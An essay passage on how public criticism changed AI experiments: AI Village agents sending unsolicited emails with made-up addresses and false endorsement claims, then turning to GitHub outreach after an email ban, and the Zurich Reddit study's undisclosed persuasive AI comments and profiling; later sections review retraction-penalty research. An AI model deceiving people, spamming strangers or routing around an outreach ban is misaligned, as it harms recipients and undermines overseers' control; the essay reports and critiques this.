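The first warning came in November 2025. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks to promote a benefits calculator and a word puzzle. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. In an earlier wording of the post, which Willison quotes, Tekofsky wrote that the agents had sent about 300.

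Most of the emails contained false claims. The charity Heifer International had declined to work with the agents, but the agents told other charities that it had "validated" their tool. Tekofsky was interested in whether the models were lying and said little about whether the recipients should have received the emails at all. Sage did not restrict the agents' email at that point.

In the week of Christmas, Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told the agents to do random acts of kindness. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, which practically required the agents to contact people. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a log on Sage's website, they sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. (A Claude model wrote the summaries in these logs, and Sage warns that they may contain mistakes.)

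One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's published records. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the email address of whoever wrote the change. It sent the message within about six minutes of recording the address. It then checked in several ways that the email had gone out, but it never checked whether Pike would want it.

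Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Other recipients complained to the agents directly. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another programmer, asked the agent to tell all the other agents that spamming people is not kind, and to confirm that it had done so.

The email to Pike included a link to the project and a notice that the sender was an AI system. Willison still saw comments blaming Anthropic, because the agent had signed the email with the name of Anthropic's model.

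### Willison's objection and Binksmith's reply

Willison thought Tekofsky's post about the earlier emails had missed the point. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, but that the project was wasting the time of people "who had nothing to do with the experiment". He objected to Sage sending unsolicited email without any human review, and argued that only a person should decide to contact a stranger.

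Binksmith replied on Twitter that the accounts were there so the project could observe agents doing real-world tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. But Pike had reacted strongly and others had responded more negatively than the team expected, so the team had told the agents not to send unsolicited email during that day's run. He conceded that the team should probably have done this when the agents began writing to charities.

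It is unclear whether Willison's article influenced this decision. In his reply, Binksmith presents the instruction as one the team had already given, and he cites Pike's anger and the general reaction as the reasons.

### Whether the new rule held

Banning one way of reaching strangers can lead an agent to try another, and Sage had to extend the rule almost at once. According to the log, Binksmith announced the ban on unsolicited email at 18:00 on 26 December, and the agents turned to preparing contributions to other people's software projects. At 18:37 he also banned comments and proposed code changes on GitHub.

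emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* reports that its own review of the agents' activity confirmed the new instruction. That is useful outside evidence that Sage did what it said, but it doesn't establish how well the agents obeyed in later months. The record for those months is mixed:

- In February 2026, San Francisco's parks department told agents who were organising a clean-up that it needed three to four weeks' notice, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* Somebody must have contacted the department first, but the log doesn't say whether Sage had approved this.
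- In early April, agents posted appeals for donations to Doctors Without Borders on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the names Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026). A public forum post is not an email to a stranger, so these appeals were outside the rule as Binksmith first worded it.
- During the same fundraiser, an agent tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, two discussion sites with mostly human readers, as AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether the agent had permission.

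Sage introduced a stronger procedure in mid-April. According to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), the agents received a tool for requesting approval of unsolicited outreach. A fault wiped out the first day's requests, and approvals were slow afterwards. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that agents now need approval before contacting real people or posting on websites meant for humans. Staff see the recipient and the text, and approve a request only if the message should be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents may still answer people who wrote to them first.

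This is close to the human review that Willison asked for, although it came almost four months later. Binksmith gives a different reason for it, saying that agents often overestimated how much people would value their messages or didn't consider this. The procedure also allows some unsolicited contact that the December ban prohibited. The rule was still in a later copy of AI Village's FAQ, from when the agents ran for eight hours a day instead of four.

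The limit is still soft, because agents keep their email accounts and the software only tells an agent not to go ahead when staff refuse its request. Willison first thought Sage should disable the accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere, so the project would need an instruction anyway. A firmer limit would have to control the agents' internet connection as well as their accounts.

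Sage has offered researchers more than a year of the agents' transcripts, which they could use to measure how well the rule worked. They would need to compare the number of unsolicited messages to strangers per hour of agent activity before and after 26 December, because the number of agents and their working hours both grew. The rule change is well documented, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

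The rule may also have made the project less informative. Sage wanted to see what agents do when left alone, and it can no longer observe how they approach strangers without supervision. The April fundraiser raised $510, compared with about $2,000 a year earlier, but AI Village attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, so the difference doesn't measure the rule's effect.

Other projects did not adopt it. In September 2026, the security specialist Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails from agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One came from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its operator had forbidden it to forge documents but had evidently not stopped it from emailing strangers.

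### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich deliberately deceived users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the researchers posted 1,783 comments without revealing that an AI had written them, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. On some accounts, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers say they checked each comment for harmful content before posting it.

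The researchers also tailored some replies to the recipient, using a separate model to infer the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions, in which the researchers told the model that participants had given informed consent, although nobody had asked them, and that it need not worry about privacy.

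According to the researchers' draft, personalised comments persuaded people 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the study, therefore added about one percentage point. These figures never went through peer review, but they suggest the researchers could have shown how persuasive the models were without using anyone's personal details.

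The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the study was "exceptionally challenging" and that they should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow it.

### From a private complaint to a withdrawn paper

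The forum's moderators learned about the experiment after the researchers had finished collecting data. They complained to the university, asking for an apology and for the study not to be published. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. But it judged the risks minimal, and replied that it had no power to block publication and that doing so would be disproportionate to the value of the findings.

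In late April 2025, the moderators told the forum's members about the study. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were arguing with other people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum instead of experimenting on its members. They also said they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and listed studies the forum had taken part in. The Zurich team apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the importance of the subject justified it.

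On the Monday after the moderators' post, Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing "formal legal demands" and had banned all the accounts involved. The university then told journalists that the researchers had themselves decided not to publish. It added that the ethics committee intended to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before experiments on their platforms.

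The results stayed public after the researchers decided not to publish the paper. They had already shared a draft, newspapers and websites had reported the main figures, and Retraction Watch kept a copy available after public access to the original ended. Withholding the paper also could not undo the deception, but it might discourage other teams from deceiving people this way if they expect to lose a publication for it. The argument for publishing is that the people on the forum had already been harmed, so the public might as well have a reviewed account of what the study found.

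### The missing outcome in Zurich

It is unclear whether the stricter review ever took effect. Coverage from spring 2025 describes only what the committee intended to do, and the university does not appear to have published a new procedure or the results of its internal investigation. According to The Decoder, handling the complaint had already led the committee to recommend more thorough review and better coordination with online communities. The moderators' private complaint may therefore have done more than the press to prompt the promise.

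The outcome for data protection is also unknown. Swissinfo reported that Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner for the canton of Zurich, was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users. Before she could investigate, she had to establish whether the university or individual researchers were responsible for the study.

A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had refined its automated tools for detecting such activity (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). This protects Reddit's users a little better, but it doesn't change how researchers plan their work.

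### Comparing the three cases

Researchers made the clearest changes in the two cases where critics identified people who had not agreed to take part and said what the researchers should do about it.

| | Yue | AI Village | University of Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Gave an agent access to her own mail | Let agents email strangers | Posted undisclosed AI comments and profiled users |
| Outsiders the critics identified | Hardly any | Pike and other recipients | The forum's members |
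| What critics asked for | Mostly nothing specific; Crawford wanted testing and audits | An end to unsolicited email without human review | An apology, no publication, and contact with the forum beforehand |
| Documented change | None by Yue or Meta; new stop phrases in OpenClaw | A ban within about a day, and approval by staff from April 2026 | A formal warning, and no publication |
| Still unknown | Whether she changed her habits | How many unsolicited messages agents sent after the ban | Whether ethics review became stricter |

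OpenClaw's new stop phrases fit the same pattern. Yue's screenshots showed exactly which messages had failed, and the developers were able to fix the problem quickly. Crawford's demand for audits was also specific, but it would have required many companies to act, and none had a particular duty to go first.

The pattern could still have other causes. Legal pressure is a serious possibility in Zurich, where the university had refused to block publication when only the moderators were asking. The researchers' decision became public after both Lee's announcement and several days of bad press, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. Sage changed its rules within about a day, and none of the coverage mentions a legal threat. Critics don't always need lawyers, but they may need them when the change means giving up a lot of work, as it did for the Zurich team, which gave up a paper based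 on months of research. Adding an instruction to a prompt takes only minutes.

The account bans explain less, because Reddit imposed them after the experiment had ended. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* asks why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain if it could detect the accounts earlier. There is no report that Google suspended the AI Village accounts.

Sage might have acted even without the criticism, because the problem was growing. Only a few dozen emails reached people in the autumn, compared with hundreds in the week of Christmas. Binksmith said the team hadn't needed to think about the question until recently. But he also cited the public reaction as a reason, and he had no obvious motive to invent it.

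### Famous complainants and famous cases

Sage probably changed its rules partly because Pike and van Rossum are famous. In November, it knew that its agents had sent charities false claims about an endorsement and left the rules alone, but in December it changed them almost immediately after the agents sent some well-known programmers a polite thank-you note. The earlier emails were arguably worse, since a charity might have relied on them. However, the charities may not have complained, and Heifer only turned the agents down. A project that waits for complaints will hear mostly from people who have an audience and are confident enough to complain.

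All three cases also attracted a lot of press, and a complaint that a research team quietly ignored or quietly acted on would be much harder to find. We therefore can't tell how often criticism works from two documented changes in three famous cases. Estimating that would require collecting all the complaints, including private ones, that a group of laboratories and ethics committees received over a period, and following up each one.

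### Ridicule and specific criticism

Ridicule was of some use. Pike's post expressed only anger and asked for nothing, but Binksmith mentioned it as a reason for changing the rules. An angry reaction can alert researchers to a harm they had underestimated, though it gives them little help in deciding what to do next. The emails from van Rossum and Abramov were much clearer about what to do.

Critics who mocked researchers without requesting a change seem to have achieved less. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, made fun of Binksmith's "breezy" reply and of how little money the agents had raised for charity. Sage continued the experiment, and there is no sign that the joke about money led it to change anything. Most of Yue's critics likewise left her nothing to do except admit her mistake, which she had already done.

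The Zurich moderators were the most thorough of the critics. They documented what had happened, listed the accounts, made specific requests and described a better way to do the research. But even they did not get the university to commit to a date for publishing its new review process, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee kept its promise.

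## Studies of what public error costs a researcher

Public criticism can also affect researchers who only watch it. Those who saw Yue mocked may have taken more care with their own agents, or they may have decided never to post about a mishap.

Deterrence means people avoid a risky practice because they fear the consequences, and that fear can also keep them from useful work. Learning means they understand what went wrong and change how they work. Silence means they stop telling others what they do or what went wrong. Each of these would reduce the number of mishaps people post online, so a year with few posts does little to show which one happened.

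The measurements below come from other sciences, mainly medicine and psychology. Many concern retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper.

### How much trust a retraction costs

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, followed 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted between 1980 and 2009. They compared them with 759 faculty members whose articles had appeared next to the retracted ones in the same journals. They measured citations to papers that each person had written before the retraction, leaving out papers on the same narrow topic. The quality of those papers could not have changed, so a fall in citations presumably reflects a loss of trust in the author.

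Citations fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group. The drop was 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after honest mistakes, such as contaminated samples. The overall drop showed no sign of shrinking over ten years.

Citation counts don't measure all of the damage. Azoulay and colleagues describe Charles Glueck, a cholesterol researcher whom the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) censured in 1987 for serious misconduct. He had to resign from his university post and never received NIH money again, though he found a job at a hospital and was still doing research in 2014.

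To explain the pattern, they use a model of how readers revise their opinion of a scientist. Suppose readers believe with probability p that a researcher is reliable, and unreliable researchers have retractions α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, the probability falls to:

p ÷ (p + α × (1 − p))

If α is 4, a researcher whom readers thought 90% likely to be reliable drops to 69%, and one at 50% drops to 20%. If α is 40, the same researchers drop to 18% and 2%. A weak signal therefore does the most damage to middling reputations, while a strong signal does the most damage to excellent ones. The data roughly fit this. After misconduct, the most-cited quarter of authors lost more than the rest, but after honest mistakes eminence made little difference. However, the subgroups are small, and the evidence that eminent authors lost more than others after misconduct is statistically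 weak.

The same formula can help judge a mishap with an AI agent. If careful and careless researchers lose control of an agent equally often, α is 1 and the loss of control is no reason to think less of the researcher. By this measure, the agent's failure to recognise Yue's stop messages says less about how careful she was than the unneeded access she gave it.

One result doesn't fit the model. Misconduct accounted for about the same share of retractions among eminent and less eminent authors, so it should not have been an especially informative signal. Azoulay and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that more people hear about misconduct by a famous scientist. If so, part of the penalty depends on how many people hear about the misconduct.

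### Errors that authors report themselves

Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, examined 1,423 retractions across the sciences. In about 22% of them, the authors had reported the error themselves. Compared with similar papers, the retracted papers lost 86.2% of their citations if the authors had reported the error and 81.5% if they had not. Both losses are appropriate, because readers have no reason to rely on a withdrawn result, whoever found the error.

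Citations to the authors' earlier papers are a better measure of reputation. They fell when somebody else had exposed the error, but not when the authors had reported it themselves.

This is encouraging for a researcher deciding whether to report their own error, but it doesn't prove that self-reporting protected anyone. Authors choose whether to report themselves, and the mistakes of those who do are probably more innocent on average. A fraudster who confessed might not get the same treatment.

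### Public attention and leaving science

*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) provides the closest evidence on publicity. The study matched 2,743 researchers who had papers retracted with others who had no retractions but were of the same gender, in the same field, at institutions of the same rank, and had similar publication records. Those with retractions stopped publishing earlier, and the gap was wider when the retraction had received more attention in the news and on social media.

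The wider gap may be due to the severity of the offence rather than publicity. Fraud attracts more attention than a statistical slip and gives employers a better reason to dismiss someone. The comparison authors had no retractions, so matching could not control for severity. The attention score measures only the volume of discussion, so a sympathetic article can count as much as a hostile one.

In the study, 45.9% of the authors who had left publishing by 2020 left around the time of their retraction. That percentage excludes authors who were still publishing, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of all authors with a retraction quit. It also counts the 16.9% who stopped in the year before the retraction, some of whom may have been leaving anyway.

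Authors in the first three years of their careers were much more likely to stop publishing. Those who continued kept and gained more collaborators, on average, than similar authors without a retraction. However, the collaborators they kept were less senior, and the comparison leaves out everyone whose career had already ended.

Junior researchers also seem to suffer more than senior ones on the same team. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) report in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* that eminent co-authors of a retracted paper lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent ones lost substantially more, especially if they had worked with somebody eminent. Azoulay and colleagues found that eminent scientists lost more after misconduct, but they compared people on different papers, all already faculty members, so the two findings are compatible. Readers may blame the junior members of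 a team when they can't tell who was at fault. If a laboratory's agent harms outsiders, a named junior engineer may likewise suffer more than the director who approved the test.

Retractions also harm researchers who were not involved. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, studied more than 1,100 retractions and found a lasting decline of 5% to 10% in citations to related articles. The affected fields also produced fewer new articles and received less funding. Scientists may have avoided these fields to protect their reputations, or because they learnt that the earlier findings were unsound. Both explanations predict the same decline, and the researchers could not fully separate them.

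A retraction is a formal judgement on published research, and scientists who relied on the paper have to reconsider their own work. Yue's mishap invalidated no paper, so nobody had a scientific reason to stop citing her. Retraction studies may therefore overstate the professional harm from a private mishap. They may also offer little evidence about the harm from ridicule, because 64% of the retracted papers in the study by Memon and colleagues never received any online attention, while millions of people saw Yue's post.

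### What scientists expect colleagues to think

Fear of a penalty can keep people silent even if the real penalty is small. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to replicate a study. Some imagined the study was their own and predicted how colleagues would judge them. Others imagined it was someone else's and said how they would judge that person.

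On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean a worse reputation, predictions about oneself averaged 2.87 and judgements of someone else averaged 2.24. The gap is about one standard deviation, or 23% of the variance in the ratings as measured by partial eta squared. The researchers conclude that scientists overestimate the harm to their reputations.

Another explanation is that people underestimate their own harshness. One group predicted what "other scientists" would do, while the other described what they would do themselves, and most people like to think of themselves as fair. The study didn't observe anyone judging a real colleague. It also had no condition without a failed replication, so it can't show how much such a failure damages a researcher's reputation. The participants were volunteers, mostly psychologists, and many had heard about the survey on Twitter.

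The scenarios also varied whether the original scientist admitted being wrong. Participants who judged somebody else gave an average of 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 after a refusal, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Those who imagined themselves in the situation expected almost no benefit from admitting it.

*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) put similar questions to 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 psychology researchers. Participants rated a scientist who had published an interesting result, then rated the scientist again after learning what happened next. The table shows the changes in the general public's ratings, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

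| What the scientist did after publishing | Change in perceived ability | Change in perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to repeat the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Failed to repeat the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| Moved on without checking the result | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Researchers gave broadly similar answers, although they were more forgiving of a scientist who moved on. They also thought that a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring but certain results. This is a good reason to be cautious about the whole survey, because people may admire an honest colleague and still hire someone else. The participants also knew almost nothing about the "Researcher X" they were judging, who had not been through a week of ridicule.

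For *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer trusted one of their own findings. They accepted only cases in which the psychologists took responsibility for the mistake, and they published 13 statements. An accompanying survey suggested that such doubts are common but rarely become public. The contributors were volunteers, so any good experiences they had may not be typical.

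In one of the 13 cases, a private approach led to a public correction. A colleague wanted to use the data from Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine's study of make-up preferences for a workshop and noticed a possible flaw in the analysis. Jones and DeBruine spent a couple of days checking it, found that their key result no longer held, and asked the journal to retract the paper. The colleague could spot the problem because the data and code were open.

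### Researchers who went quiet

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) offers more direct evidence of silence. In 2003, members of the US Congress criticised NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, and a list of more than 250 grants by 157 researchers reached the NIH. The agency reviewed and defended all the grants, and nobody lost funding.

Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and then surveyed the whole group, of whom 82 replied. Of these, 51% said they now removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one explained. Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies altogether. Four people had changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy. About 10% said the controversy had made them more determined, but they also censored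 themselves.

These researchers had made no mistake, so the study shows that public attack can suppress sound work, but not whether criticism of a real error has the same effect. The answers were also self-reported, half of the group did not reply, and the study did not compare them with similar researchers who were not on the list.

Fear of colleagues also has some basis. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which 6% to 36% of US faculty supported "soft punishment", such as condemnation or an investigation, for peers who make controversial claims. This survey, too, concerns unpopular opinions rather than mistakes.

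The researchers in Kempner's study most commonly responded by changing the description of their work and carrying on. For tests on personal data, this is the most worrying response. A team that fears an outcry could keep running its agent on somebody's real mailbox and write "realistic email data" in the paper. Reviewers would then lose the information they need to protect the correspondents, and the public record would look better even though the practice had not changed.

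### Confidential reporting and just culture

Aviation tries to avoid this problem by making it safer to report a mistake. Under a principle called just culture, an organisation does not punish honest errors but still punishes recklessness and deliberate violations.

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send a confidential report to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

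Applied to agents, the principle would treat Yue's overconfidence as an honest error, unlike the Zurich team's deliberate deception. AI Village is harder to classify because its agents had already emailed strangers once before they did it again at Christmas, and a repeat incident is easier to foresee. Whether an error counts as honest should depend on what the person knew beforehand, since someone who foresees a harm and ignores it is closer to recklessness.

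A version of the aviation scheme for AI agents should send reports to an organisation that neither employs the researcher nor sells the agent, because an AI company has a commercial interest in keeping reports about its own product quiet. Reports are also harder to anonymise in a small field, where colleagues may guess who wrote about an unusual agent in a well-known laboratory.

The number of reports is an ambiguous measure of success. It may rise because people have become more honest, more of them are using agents, or the agents have become worse. A better measure is the share of known incidents that somebody reports. Airlines can compare reports with flight recorder data, and laboratories could compare them with their agents' logs. A laboratory could also judge the quality of reports by how often they contain enough detail for someone else to reproduce the fault.

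### What public criticism can do that private reports cannot

Confidential reports mainly help organisations that are willing to act on them. Users of a faulty agent need to know about the fault before the developer fixes it, but they can't learn about it from a report that stays inside a company. Yue warned other OpenClaw users straight away by sharing screenshots.

Publicity may also help corrections reach readers, and a correction that nobody mentions is unlikely to change what people believe. According to *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025), retractions of highly cited papers attract more online attention, with about 20 extra mentions for every 100 citations the paper already had. These papers also lose more citations afterwards, relative to similar papers that were not retracted. This is partly because a famous paper has more citations to lose, and neither result proves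 that the attention caused the loss in citations.

Private procedures can also protect institutions. The University of Zurich refused to block publication while the complaint was private. Azoulay and colleagues observe that retraction notices often blur the difference between an honest mistake and misconduct, partly to avoid lawsuits. This is bad for readers and unfair to honest scientists, whom colleagues may suspect of misconduct. Azoulay and colleagues propose publishing plain findings of fact with each retraction. In The Scientist's *Supplemental Costs of Retractions*, Azoulay also calls a transparent retraction process part of the scientific system and wants journals to help explain why papers are retracted.

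Public criticism is most justified when it reports facts about conduct that others need to know, such as what access the agent had, whose data was exposed and which safeguard failed. Ridicule may discourage the next person from disclosing such facts.

### Telling the three responses apart

None of the studies above followed AI safety researchers, so they can't show whether criticism has made such researchers more careful or more silent. Comparing public reports with laboratories' incident logs would help. Suppose a group of laboratories publicly reports 10 incidents in one year and 4 in the year after a widely mocked case. If their logs contain 20 incidents in the first year and 8 in the second, researchers still report half of them, and safety has improved. If the logs contain 20 in both years, the reporting rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, which suggests that researchers have become more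 silent.

Deterrence and learning both reduce the number of incidents, so the logs alone would not be enough to tell them apart. Somebody would also have to look at what the laboratories now do.

| Response | Evidence that would support it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Teams avoid live mailboxes, including for studies with good safeguards, and name public reaction as a reason | An employer's ban, legal advice or better synthetic data |
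| Learning | Teams continue similar work but fix the fault that the case exposed, and that fault becomes rarer | A product update that removes the fault for everyone |
| Silence | Logs or anonymous surveys show as many incidents as before, but public reports become fewer or vaguer | Incidents that are less serious, or so familiar that nobody thinks them worth reporting |

A comparison group would make the evidence much stronger. Researchers could compare teams that test email agents with teams that test coding agents, before and after a scandal about email. If reporting fell only among the email teams, the scandal would be a more likely cause than a general change in how laboratories communicate. The coding teams would have read the same jokes about the scandal, though, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.

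An experiment would be easier to run. Researchers could randomly assign AI safety staff to read about the same mishap followed by ridicule, specific criticism or no reaction, then ask which precautions they would take and whether they would disclose a similar mishap of their own. The answers would still be predictions about imagined events, like those in Fetterman and Sassenberg's study. If participants consented, laboratories could later test the predictions by checking how many of the incidents in the agents' logs participants had reported.
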